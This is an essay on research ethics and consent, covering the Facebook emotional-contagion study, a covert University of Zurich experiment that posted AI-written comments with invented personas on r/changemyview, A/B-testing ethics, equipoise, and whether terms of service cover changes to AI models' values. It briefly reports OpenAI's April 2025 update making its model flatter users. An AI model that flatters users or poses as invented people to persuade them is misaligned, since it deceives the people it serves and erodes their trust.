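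The Nuremberg judges left these decisions to the scientists in charge. A 1975 revision of the Helsinki declaration added review by an independent committee. Under the Common Rule, that committee is an institutional review board (IRB), often at the researchers' own university.

### When a board can waive consent

An IRB can waive consent if the research carries no more than minimal risk, researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. Researchers must also tell people about the study afterwards whenever appropriate. These four conditions applied in 2012. A later revision added that researchers may use information identifying people only if they could not practicably do the study without it.

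Suppose a hospital wants to know which of two reminder letters brings more patients to their appointments. Asking patients for consent would itself remind them, so the study could not work without a waiver of consent. The letters are harmless, and the hospital can explain the study later.

The Belmont commission warned researchers not to confuse cases where asking people first would ruin the study with cases where it would merely be inconvenient. It suggested that researchers can often invite people to a study and tell them that they will learn some of its features only at the end.

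### Why the Common Rule often misses companies

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). A company testing a pill must follow similar rules because the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. A social network that pays for a test of its own feed usually does not have to follow either set of rules. State law can go further. Since 2002, Maryland has applied the Common Rule to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it.

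The definition of research leaves a second gap, because it covers only investigations designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two versions of a product just to decide which to launch can argue that it wants to learn only about that product.

### One week in January 2012

Facebook's News Feed shows users their friends' posts. Friends post more than most people can read, so a program chooses what to show. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment that altered this selection from 11 to 18 January 2012. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University. The three researchers wanted to know whether moods spread through written posts alone. Some writers had suggested instead that seeing friends' happiness makes people feel worse.

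A program classed a friend's post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. In one experiment, each time a user loaded the feed, each positive post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out, depending on the user. A parallel experiment did the same with negative posts. Users could still find every post on the friend's own page.

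Each experiment needed its own control group, because 46.8 percent of posts contained positive words and only 22.4 percent contained negative ones. Leaving out a tenth of positive posts removes 4.68 percent of all posts, so the matching control users had 4.68 percent of the posts in their feeds left out at random. Otherwise the result might have come from seeing fewer posts overall rather than fewer positive ones.

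The study measured the shares of positive and negative words in users' own posts that week. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once.

| Facebook showed fewer | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 |
| Negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 |

The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. Users wrote roughly 200 words each during the week, so five people shown fewer positive posts wrote, in total, about one fewer positive word than they otherwise would have.

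The smallest published effect, 0.001 standard deviations for the rise in negative words, looks like a misprint. For *N* people split into two equal groups, an effect is about 2*t*/√*N*, where *t* is the number of standard errors between the result and zero. Here *t* was 2.71 and *N* was about 310,000, which gives 0.01. The same formula reproduces the other three published figures.

Word counts also measure what people write, which may differ from what they feel. "I'm not happy" contains a positive word, and people may write a subdued post just to match the tone around them. Kramer and colleagues reply that imitation can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words. But that effect was only 0.008 standard deviations and, at 2.19 standard errors from zero, barely passed the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

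The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote, which was of more obvious commercial interest. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 percent fewer words, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 percent fewer. Kramer and colleagues describe the experiment as one of Facebook's regular tests, in this case of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

### Cornell's decision and the journal's concern

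No ethics board reviewed the experiment as research on people. Cornell's IRB decided that it fell outside the university's human research protection program because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Yet according to the paper, all three authors designed the research, and Kramer alone ran it and analyzed the data. Academics could help design an experiment on almost 700,000 people and publish it without the review they would have needed to run it themselves. Science-Based Medicine's *Did Facebook and PNAS violate human research protections in an unethical experiment* pointed out that the paper didn't mention IRB approval. Some early press coverage wrongly reported that a university board had approved the experiment.

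Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy, which everyone does when opening an account. Kashmir Hill reported in Forbes in 2014 that Facebook had added the word "research" to the policy in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Nobody learned from the policy that this study existed, how long it would last or how to leave it.

The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which requires its authors to follow the Common Rule. In July 2014, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not prohibit using the data afterwards. Verma still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices may not have been fully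 consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

### The case against Facebook and the case for it

According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics mainly complained that participants had given no consent beyond the standard terms of service and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. Facebook didn't tell users afterwards that they had taken part. The study's paper doesn't describe any screening of vulnerable people. Anyone who viewed Facebook in English could be included, and Facebook accepted members from the age of 13.

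The lack of screening matters even though the average effect was tiny. A slightly gloomier feed is a nuisance to most people but might be worse for someone with severe depression, and a few bad outcomes would barely change an average over 155,000 people. The analysis also covered only people who posted during the week, so it left out anyone who stopped posting altogether.

Facebook's defenders could say that a program was already choosing which posts users saw, and Facebook was already adjusting it, so there was no natural feed to disturb. A week of slightly different choices was well within the range of what users might have seen anyway. Facebook also published the results, so outsiders learned something and were able to object.

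This is a strong defense against the charge of harm. An IRB might well have agreed that the risk was minimal and waived consent. But Facebook's existing filtering of the feed doesn't show that users had accepted it. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues found in 2015 that 25 of the 40 Facebook users they studied didn't know a program filtered their feed. The defense is weakest as a reason for not telling people afterwards. A notice at the end of the week would have taken little effort and could not have affected the results, since the experiment was over.

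Kramer and colleagues also argued that tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale, where even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. A study can be nearly harmless to each person and still have an important total effect. But an IRB judges whether risk is minimal mainly by what could happen to each person, so its review would hardly have considered the total effect that made the finding important.

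### Fewer experiments or fewer publications?

After the paper caused an outcry, the ethicist Michelle Meyer answered the critics in July 2014, according to Relias Media's *Special Report*. She worried that condemning Facebook would drive such research underground. If so, companies would run as many experiments as before, but the public would hear about fewer of them.

Companies don't seem to have experimented less after the study. In October 2014 Facebook announced research guidelines, staff training and an internal review panel, but didn't promise to stop experimenting. Ron Kohavi and Stefan Thomke reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2017 that Facebook, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Booking.com were each running more than 10,000 online experiments a year.

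It is harder to tell whether companies published less, but they didn't stop. In 2022 researchers at LinkedIn and several universities published experiments in which more than 20 million users had seen different suggestions of people to connect with. For studies around the 2020 US election, Facebook's parent company worked with outside academics and asked people for consent before changing their feeds. The election studies suggest that the scandal, or at least the years of criticism that followed, improved how Facebook ran some of the research it published.

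But published studies are a tiny share of the tens of thousands of tests that companies run each year, and nobody outside knows what the rest contain. OpenAI's detailed public account of its April 2025 test, for example, came after the update had gone wrong. A company might have dropped a paper because of the scandal, or because the result was dull or commercially valuable. Meyer's prediction is plausible, but there is no good count to test it with.

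### AI-written comments on r/changemyview

A second scandal involved language models. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted nearly 1,800 AI-written comments there in more than 1,000 threads, according to Synopsis. They wanted to measure how persuasive the comments were.

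The forum banned AI-generated comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts also claimed to belong to a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said that they had checked every comment for harmful content and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible.

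Unlike Facebook's experiment, this one went before a university ethics committee. Ho (2025) reports in the Washington Post that it was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce polarization. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee called it "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024 and advised the researchers to inform participants "as much as possible" and follow Reddit's rules. The researchers did not follow the forum's rules, and participants learned of the study only after it was over. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

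The researchers' best argument is that people on this forum had asked for someone to change their minds, but they had asked other people, under rules that excluded machines. Readers give weight to a rape survivor's argument partly because of what the writer has lived through, and this survivor was invented. Facebook had hidden real posts from users' feeds, whereas the Zurich researchers supplied false testimony.

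Researchers could also study persuasion without running secret experiments on a public forum. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. The later experiment with covert arguments about basic income, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, used a custom-built chatbot instead of a public forum. Such studies are somewhat less realistic, but they make it hard to argue that deceiving strangers on Reddit was necessary.

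The experiment may also have harmed people who never read any of its comments. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

The moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April 2025 and asked the university to prevent publication. The university replied that it had no power to do this, and that suppressing the study would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. According to the moderators, it had also given the principal investigator a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Within days the researchers apologized and decided not to publish.

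It remained unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that nobody from the university was working on it at the time. Cornell had similarly treated the Facebook experiment as somebody else's work. The Zurich committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

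### What carries over to a model's values

Many of the protections in these codes would also suit a change to a model's values. A company could have independent reviewers examine the plan, keep vulnerable people out of the first trial and tell everyone afterwards what it had changed. If telling each person in advance would spoil a test, the company could coordinate with communities, as Zurich has promised to do. For example, it could show a new rule about elderly parents to organizations of older people and family carers before trying it.

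The Belmont commission also said that a doctor who departs from standard practice isn't necessarily doing research, but should formally study a radically new procedure early on to find out whether it is safe and effective. By the same reasoning, a company that makes a major change to a model's values would have a duty to study the effects, even if its only aim is a better product.

The legal test for whether research rules apply fits AI releases poorly, because it depends on whether someone is trying to produce general knowledge. A company that carefully compares two sets of values and plans to publish looks more like a researcher than one that gives new values to everybody and measures nothing, though the second may expose far more people. In a footnote, the Belmont commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and suggested that a successor body take up the problem.

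Rules on consent and withdrawal are also harder to apply to model releases. Someone who leaves a drug trial can usually go back to ordinary treatment. A user who refuses a new model's values still gets those of the old model, if the company keeps it available, and may never have agreed to those either.

The minimal-risk test compares a study's possible harms with those of daily life, which causes two problems. Once people consult an AI assistant every day, its influence becomes part of the daily life against which a review board would judge the next change to the assistant. The test also takes little account of how many people are exposed, although a harm too rare to worry a board reviewing a study of 400 people can still affect many among a billion users.

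The codes also mainly protect the people researchers study. If a company tested two answers to the question about the 81-year-old mother, the daughter would be the subject and would receive the consent form. The mother is the one who might have to move, but she would probably not count as a subject unless the company collected identifiable information about her.

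## Whether release to everyone is worse than a randomized comparison

If a company releases a model with new values to half of its users to compare them with the other half, critics may call this an experiment on people and ask which committee approved it, though most people will call releasing the same model to everyone an update. Michelle Meyer, the bioethicist who answered Facebook's critics in 2014, argues that people who object only to the comparison are often objecting to the better option.

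### Meyer's argument

Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, discusses an employer who suspects that some of her staff save too little for retirement. The employer considers adding a line to the yearly letter about the company's savings plan, telling each employee what colleagues of a similar age are saving. Few people would mind if she sent everyone the old letter or everyone the new one. But to learn whether the new letter raises savings, she would have to toss a coin for each employee and compare the two groups.

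With A for the old letter and B for the new one, the argument is:

1. Giving A to everyone is acceptable.
2. Giving B to everyone is acceptable.
3. Random assignment gives each person A or B and nothing else.
4. Random assignment also produces knowledge about which is better.
5. So random assignment is at least as acceptable as giving everyone A or giving everyone B.

Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to find it more suspect to compare A with B than to give everyone one of them untested. *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015) calls this a "moral-cognitive mistake", in which people notice the risk and the unequal power in the experiment but overlook them in the release. *Terracotta*, an article about software for research in schools, similarly argues that whenever a teacher tries something new on a whole class, the pupils run the same risk of worse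 teaching as in a controlled experiment.

Meyer requires the risk to be low and the test to be about how a practice affects the people who live with it, so that they stand to gain from the answer. Like the Belmont commission, Meyer doesn't accept inconvenience as a reason to skip consent. In the slide presentation *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer adds that neither option should be known to be better, that people shouldn't have personal reasons to prefer one, and that treating people unequally for a while must be tolerable. Meyer also favors outside review before such tests and an explanation to participants afterwards, and thinks Facebook's study should have had both.

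### Do people dislike experiments more than the policies in them?

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 people, covering nine topics from health care to self-driving cars. Each person read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

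In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections from tubes that doctors insert into large veins. One group of participants read that he would print a safety checklist on the doctors' badges, and rated this 3.93 on average. A second group read that he would hang the checklist on the wall as a poster, and rated this 4.35. A third group read that he would randomly assign patients to the badge or the poster, and rated this 2.74.

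In four experiments, the researchers sorted participants' explanations of their ratings by theme. Of those who read about a test, 18 percent complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a single policy said this, though nobody had asked those patients either. Another common complaint, from 24 percent, was that the decision-maker was experimenting on people or treating them as guinea pigs. Almost one participant in ten thought experts already knew the right answer or ought to. Patrick Heck, one of the researchers, suggests in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that patients feel safer if they imagine the hospital's director knows what works. Health professionals reacted much as other people did.

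*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a more mundane explanation. Suppose 30 percent of people can't digest dairy and another 30 percent are allergic to peanuts. If a host plans to serve everyone a dairy dessert, 30 percent will object, and the same share will object to a peanut dessert. If the host plans to assign the two desserts at random, 60 percent will object, even if none of them objects to experiments. Researchers should therefore compare each person's rating of the experiment with that person's rating of whichever policy they like less.

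Participants in the original studies had rated only one option each, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how each person would have rated the policy they liked less. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies, found a correlation of 0.33 between the ratings, and paired the original ratings to match it. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the less-liked policy averaged 3.44 and the test 3.48, so this comparison showed no aversion to the test. They did not reanalyze the other two scenarios, including the hospital one, but objected to Meyer and colleagues' wording. In the hospital scenario, only people who read about the test learned that the director had two ways of saving lives and was withholding one of them from each patient.

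Meyer and colleagues denied that this corrected an error in their analysis, and called it a different conclusion drawn from a mix of old and new data. Four of the researchers then ran the direct comparison in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), in which 1,955 people rated and ranked both policies and the test in five scenarios.

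| Scenario | Average rating of the test | Average rating of each person's less-liked policy | Objected to the test but to neither policy | Ranked the test best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.33 | 3.63 | 27% | 37% |
| Choice of drug at a walk-in clinic | 3.47 | 3.86 | 27% | 59% |
| Genetic testing for consumers | 3.17 | 3.65 | 27% | 23% |
| Retirement plans | 3.36 | 3.77 | 26% | 34% |
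| Self-driving cars | 3.62 | 3.31 | 16% | 42% |

In four of the five scenarios, people rated the test below even the policy they liked less, meeting the stricter standard the critics had proposed. Every participant also knew about both options this time, so the badge and the poster were presented more equally. Dietvorst and colleagues had said beforehand that such a design would fix the statistics but not the wording.

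Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, questioned whether experiment aversion held in other settings. Mažar worked with Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. The three got the original result when they repeated an original study exactly, but six modified versions gave no effect or a mixed one. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the modified versions differed from the original in several ways at once, so nobody could tell which change had mattered.

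It seems safe to conclude that a sizable minority will, in some situations, object to a test of two policies even though they would have accepted either one. It is still unclear whether randomizing is what bothers them and how often this happens outside questionnaires. The ratings also don't show whether the objectors are mistaken, which depends on Meyer's premises. But such objections give companies a bad incentive, since a manager who expects people to be angry about a test but not about an untested release may choose the release.

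### Meyer's premises and a model's values

If the host in the dessert example assigns desserts by coin toss, half of the guests who can't have dairy get dairy, and half of those allergic to peanuts get peanuts. Each of these halves is 15 percent of the guests, so 30 percent get something they can't eat, the same share as if everyone had been served the same dessert. Randomizing makes nothing worse overall, which supports Meyer, but the host could have avoided harming anyone by asking the guests what they can eat.

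A model's values are more like the desserts than the badge and the poster, because many users will care whether a model sides with independence or with family duty, and they will disagree about which it should favor. Meyer's condition that people have no personal reason to prefer A or B will therefore often not be met, and asking them may be better than either the randomized test or release to everyone.

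Some critics would deny that a company may impose either set of values on people who haven't agreed. Meyer allows for this objection. If Facebook tuned its News Feed to swing an election, she writes, the right response would be to stop it, not to measure how well it worked. The same would apply to a model that secretly steered its users toward a party. Ordinary value changes can't be fully stopped, though, because a general-purpose assistant has to have some values. Someone who thinks the company has no right to choose them has as much reason to object to the release as to the test. Meyer's conclusion still holds, but only as a comparison between two options that may both be wrong.

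The premise that random assignment gives people nothing but A or B fails when one person's outcome depends on which version others have. For example, if one version writes honest job references and the other inflates them, applicants with honest references are at a disadvantage when both versions are in use. It could then be acceptable to give everyone A or to give everyone B, but unfair to give A to some people and B to others.

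Besides giving people version A or B, a randomized test treats them unequally. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* summarizes a 2013 paper in which Stéphane Baele listed ethical problems with randomized trials in development economics, including that randomizing treats equal people unequally and that trials without consent use people as means. In a test of a model's values, two daughters who ask the same question about similar mothers might get opposing moral guidance. If a user complains about a value the company believes in, the company can give its reasons for that value. But the only reason it can give the daughters for the difference in their guidance is that a program assigned it at random.

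This complaint has some weight, but much of the guidance people get already depends on chance. A daughter's guidance depends on which company's app she happens to install. In one study by Meyer and colleagues, participants considered a walk-in clinic where patients saw whichever doctor was free and each doctor prescribed one favorite drug to everyone. Patients were therefore getting drugs more or less at random before anyone ran a trial. Participants still thought worse of a formal test, although the gap was about 30 percent smaller than in a version without the walk-in clinic. Splitting users can even protect them as a group, because if the new values turn out to be a bad mistake, an even split exposes half of them to it rather than everyone.

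A company that releases values to everyone without asking hardly treats people with more respect than one that runs a randomized comparison. The charge that a comparison uses people as means is stronger when staff suspect that one version is worse and give it to people anyway to make sure, because the company then accepts that those users may be worse off for the sake of information.

It matters what the information from a test is for. *The frequentist vs Bayesian split in online experimentation* (Georgiev, 2024) illustrates that managers' hunches are poor guides. About half of proposed changes to business websites and apps would have had no effect or done damage if companies had released them to everyone. That is a strong reason to test, but the damage is to the business. OpenAI's A/B test of its April 2025 update likewise measured how much users approved of the model, and users approved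 of flattery.

When Meyer's op-ed appeared, the law professor Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to extract more money from customers. Meyer answered that such tests fall outside her argument. She also holds that if an innovator tests people without their consent, adds to their risk, and learns something important but changes nothing, it may have to publish the results so that users can decide for themselves. Users get no such knowledge from a universal release or from a test whose results the company keeps private, so a private test has little advantage for them beyond exposing fewer people.

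### Equipoise

Doctors who run trials usually answer the complaint about unequal treatment by appealing to equipoise, which is real uncertainty among experts about which option is better. If cardiologists know that one drug works better, a trial deprives half of its patients of that drug. But no one has good grounds to call either group's treatment worse if cardiologists don't know which drug is better.

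The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that a doctor with a hunch about which treatment is better can still enroll patients, as long as the profession as a whole is honestly divided. But Memon, Asif and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* that clinicians' own preferences threaten equipoise in practice.

Patients don't necessarily find expert uncertainty reassuring. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website about trials in everyday health care, suggests telling patients that nobody knows which treatment is better and asking them to help find out. That is honest, but it may discourage volunteers. *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research* reports that patients were less willing to join a trial when the researchers said they were in equipoise, meaning uncertain which treatment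 was better.

Ethicists disagree about almost everything, but their disagreement doesn't amount to the equipoise found in drug trials. Doctors who disagree about two drugs usually want the same thing, such as longer survival, and a trial can show them which drug provides it. Two ethicists could agree on every effect of a law on assisted dying and still disagree about whether a doctor may help a patient die. A follower of Dewey would expect some people to change their minds after seeing how the law works out, and some probably would. Still, nobody can promise participants that a trial of the law will settle the moral question, as researchers can with a large enough drug trial.

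Disagreement among experts doesn't make everyone else uncertain. A Catholic who is sure that assisted dying is wrong isn't in equipoise just because philosophers disagree about it. Meyer and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine. Two operations for breast cancer, one removing the whole breast and the other only the tumor, may treat the disease equally well, but a woman can still reasonably refuse to be assigned one at random.

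Equipoise makes more sense for the factual questions within a moral dispute. For example, experts can be unsure whether one wording of an answer leaves people better informed than another, or makes more of them feel pressured.

### A change in how a model discusses assisted dying

Since 1997 Oregon has let doctors prescribe lethal medication to some patients who are expected to die within six months. Suppose a woman there with terminal cancer asks an AI model what her options are. The current version describes hospice care and pain relief, and discusses assisted dying only if she brings it up. Its developer is considering a new version that would list assisted dying among her legal options without being asked.

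Professionals disagree about whether health workers should be the first to bring up assisted dying with a patient. A 2017 law in the Australian state of Victoria forbade them to do so. A Canadian association of clinicians who assess for and provide assisted dying advises colleagues to bring it up with patients who might qualify. One side fears that a sick person will take this as a suggestion, and the other fears that people who don't know the law will never learn they had a choice.

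Suppose 100,000 users a year ask questions like hers in places where assisted dying is legal. Under a universal release, all of them get the new answer. If it makes one more person in 1,000 feel pressured to die, that is 100 people a year. Without a comparison group, the company would probably never find out. But a universal release treats everyone alike, and if the company announces it, opponents can challenge a single public rule.

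In a randomized test with an even split, 50,000 people would get each answer in a year. That is enough to reliably detect a rise in felt pressure from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, which takes about 23,500 people per group, but far too few to detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The company would also have to choose what to count. Both sides could accept questions about whether people understood the law, had spoken to a palliative care team, and felt pushed. The company can't simply count assisted deaths, because one side would record each as a harm and the other might record it as a suffering person's wish fulfilled.

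Meyer's argument doesn't justify running this test in secret. The risk isn't low, many users have strong convictions about the subject, and most of the dying participants would die before the results could help them. The same facts count against an untested release to everyone. For risky innovations, Meyer prefers starting with small groups, almost always with informed consent, as regulators require for new drugs.

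Researchers already run reviewed studies of this general kind. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes an experiment, approved by an ethics board at the University of Pennsylvania, in which 658 people considered ethical dilemmas under three randomly assigned conditions. A company could likewise begin with healthy volunteers and imagined cases, then recruit patients through hospices. Volunteers know they are in a study, so they may react differently from a frightened person alone with a phone at night.

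Letting users choose was the respectful solution with the desserts, but it is harder here, because a model that asks "Would you like me to include assisted dying?" has already raised the subject and so given the woman the new version. The company could put the choice in the account settings, where people would see it before they were ill, but many never open their settings and would get the company's default. Choice would also make the comparison unreliable, because people who choose to hear about assisted dying probably approve of it more to begin with. If they later feel less pressed, their earlier approval may be the reason, rather than the model's answers.

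One compromise is to assign people at random and then let them refuse. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* reports that members of the public generally found such trials acceptable, although the scenarios involved a common food supplement. The company could randomly choose the model's default setting for each user, tell everyone what the setting does, and let them switch. Analysts would compare people by the default they were first given, whether or not they switched, to keep the groups comparable.

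Switching makes an effect harder to detect. If 20 percent of each group switch, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other have the new version. The difference between the groups is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the full effect, assuming that switchers respond like everyone else. The number of people needed grows by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8. Detecting the rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 would take about 65,000 people per group instead of 23,500, so the test would last about 16 months instead of six. Letting people refuse seems worth the larger, longer test.

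Even a careful test would leave part of the disagreement unresolved. If the new answers left people better informed and no more likely to feel pushed, opponents' prediction about pressure would be wrong. But someone who thinks it wrong to suggest death to a dying woman, however gently, would still object. For that person, the main difference between the test and the release is that fewer people are wronged while the test lasts.

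## Whether accepting terms of service is consent to new values

When critics say that a company changed its model's values without asking anyone, the company can answer that every user accepted its terms of service. Facebook's researchers gave this answer for their experiment on users' moods. The answer is sound only if clicking "I agree" amounts to consent and the terms cover a change of values.

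### Consent as authorization

The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two meanings of informed consent in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). A person consents in the first sense by satisfying an institution's rules, such as by signing a hospital's form, and in the second by autonomously authorizing someone else to do something. A patient who signs the form without understanding it has consented only in the first sense. A well-informed fifteen-year-old who agrees to an operation may have consented only in the second, if the law requires a parent's signature.

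On their account, people act autonomously when they act intentionally, with substantial understanding and substantially free of other people's control. Authorizing a treatment also takes more than complying with it, as a patient does by swallowing a pill because a nurse hands it over. A patient who authorizes a treatment takes on some responsibility for it.

For accepting terms of service to count as consent, the company has to disclose what it will do, and the user has to understand it and agree voluntarily. The agreement must also be specific enough to cover the change in question, since nobody can authorize an act without some idea of what it is. Research ethics codes also require that people be able to withdraw.

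American courts often treat a click as a binding contract if the terms were reasonably easy to find. That gives the company consent in the institutional sense, which may be all it needs in a lawsuit, but users may still not have authorized a change of values.

### What users of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) each reserve the company's right to change its products. The table compares the versions for American consumers.

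| | Right to change the service | Advance notice | Option for a user who disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "From time to time" | 30 days, for changes to the terms that materially harm the user | Stop using it |
| Anthropic | "At any time without notice to you" | None required, though the company will try to give notice if it stops offering a service | Stop using it |
| Google | Can add or remove features | "Reasonable" notice of material changes that harm use, except in urgent cases | Stop using it |

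None of the three sets of terms has a clause about changing a model's values or behavior. The closest passages are warnings about bad answers. OpenAI warns of offensive output that doesn't represent its views, and Anthropic warns of output inconsistent with its views. These warnings don't cover answers the company intended. For example, they wouldn't apply if OpenAI decided that its model should put an elderly parent's independence first and the model did so.

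The documents that do describe the models' values are outside the contract. Anthropic's website links to its constitution at the foot of the page, but the agreement consists only of the terms and whatever they expressly incorporate, which doesn't include the constitution. OpenAI's Model Spec is outside its agreement too, so OpenAI can rewrite the Spec without changing its terms or giving the 30 days' notice. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are dated 13 November, fifteen days after the company reorganized the Spec. They have sections on synthetic voices and on agents that make purchases, but don't mention the Spec.

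Users in Europe get somewhat more. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* promises 30 days' notice of changes that "materially adversely impact" the user, and a lawyer could argue that this includes changes to the model. But OpenAI would have to regard its own new value as harmful before it gave that notice. Anthropic promises users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland 30 days' notice, where feasible, of changes that materially reduce the features, availability or functionality of its services. Giving the model a new moral outlook on the question about the 81-year-old mother would not remove any features.

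Companies can give detailed notice when they want to. In June 2026 Google emailed users 38 days before its new terms took effect. The email, *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026), covered the cost of background internet use, the handling of disputes and new disclaimers about AI output.

None of the three sets of terms mentions that the company may randomly assign users to different versions of a model. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* do list research among the uses of personal data, but letting a company study a conversation doesn't mean agreeing to let it alter the conversation. Anthropic does let people choose whether to take part in studies, surveys and interviews, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026).

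Both companies also let users decide whether their conversations train future models, although Anthropic makes exceptions for rated answers and for conversations it flags for safety review. This choice is specific and users can later reverse it, but neither company offers a similar choice about changes to the model's values.

### Whether people read the terms

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Sovern, a scholar of consumer law, says the participants were undergraduates in a communications class. A "quick join" button let them skip the privacy policy, and 74 percent used it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that takes about half an hour to read.

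In one study, participants saw terms of service that take 15 to 17 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, according to an abstract published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. That is enough time to read about a twentieth of the text. One clause gave the company the user's first-born child. Fortune (2016) reported that 98 percent of participants missed such "gotcha" clauses.

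Students joining a network for a class might be unusually careless, so the two researchers repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over. *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* reports that 77.6 percent agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. Those who opened the documents spent about 70 seconds on the privacy policy and 81 seconds on the terms, according to YFile, York University's news site. More than four in five accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another spare organ.

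This is unsurprising given how long real policies are. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, examined 70 digital services and found that 57 had terms and privacy policies that together took at least an hour to read. The longest, from the Canadian telephone company TELUS, took more than ten hours. Obar has also argued that companies are partly to blame for unread terms because they design buttons that hurry people past them.

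Skipping the terms can still be sensible. An individual can't negotiate them, and most people can count on journalists, regulators and courts to deal with an outrageous clause. No court would have enforced the clause demanding a first-born child. Google concedes that it's "tempting to skip" its terms.

Careful reading would hardly help with changes in a model's values, though. Someone who spent a whole day on all three companies' terms would learn that the products may change, but not whether next month's model will side with the mother or the daughter. So even if users read the terms, clicking to accept them doesn't meet the disclosure and specificity requirements for consent.

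### Does continued use show acceptance?

The best defense of the companies is that users consent less by clicking "accept" than by continuing to use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the principles they want their models to follow. Users can read these, see how the model behaves and leave if they dislike it.

Faden and Beauchamp treat disclosure as a way to produce understanding, which people can also get elsewhere. A surgeon who needs an operation may already know the risks. Likewise, someone who studied the reorganized Model Spec in October 2026 and chose to keep using OpenAI's models came much closer to authorizing the new values than someone who only clicked "I agree". But even someone who had studied the document couldn't know when the models' answers would change, because OpenAI admitted that the models didn't yet fully reflect it.

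For most users, the defense depends on treating silence as consent. In the 1970s, the philosopher A. John Simmons worked out when that is reasonable. Suppose the chair of a board proposes moving a meeting from Thursday to Tuesday, asks for objections and waits. If nobody speaks, the members have consented, because they know the chair is asking for their agreement, know how long they have to object, and can object easily and with little harm to themselves.

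Continued use of a changed model rarely meets these conditions. Most users don't know they are being asked to consent to anything. OpenAI gave few details when it released the April 2025 update that made its model flatter users, and a company may edit a model's standing instructions without announcing it. Continued use also doesn't show approval of a model's values, since someone may keep using it because it is good with spreadsheets.

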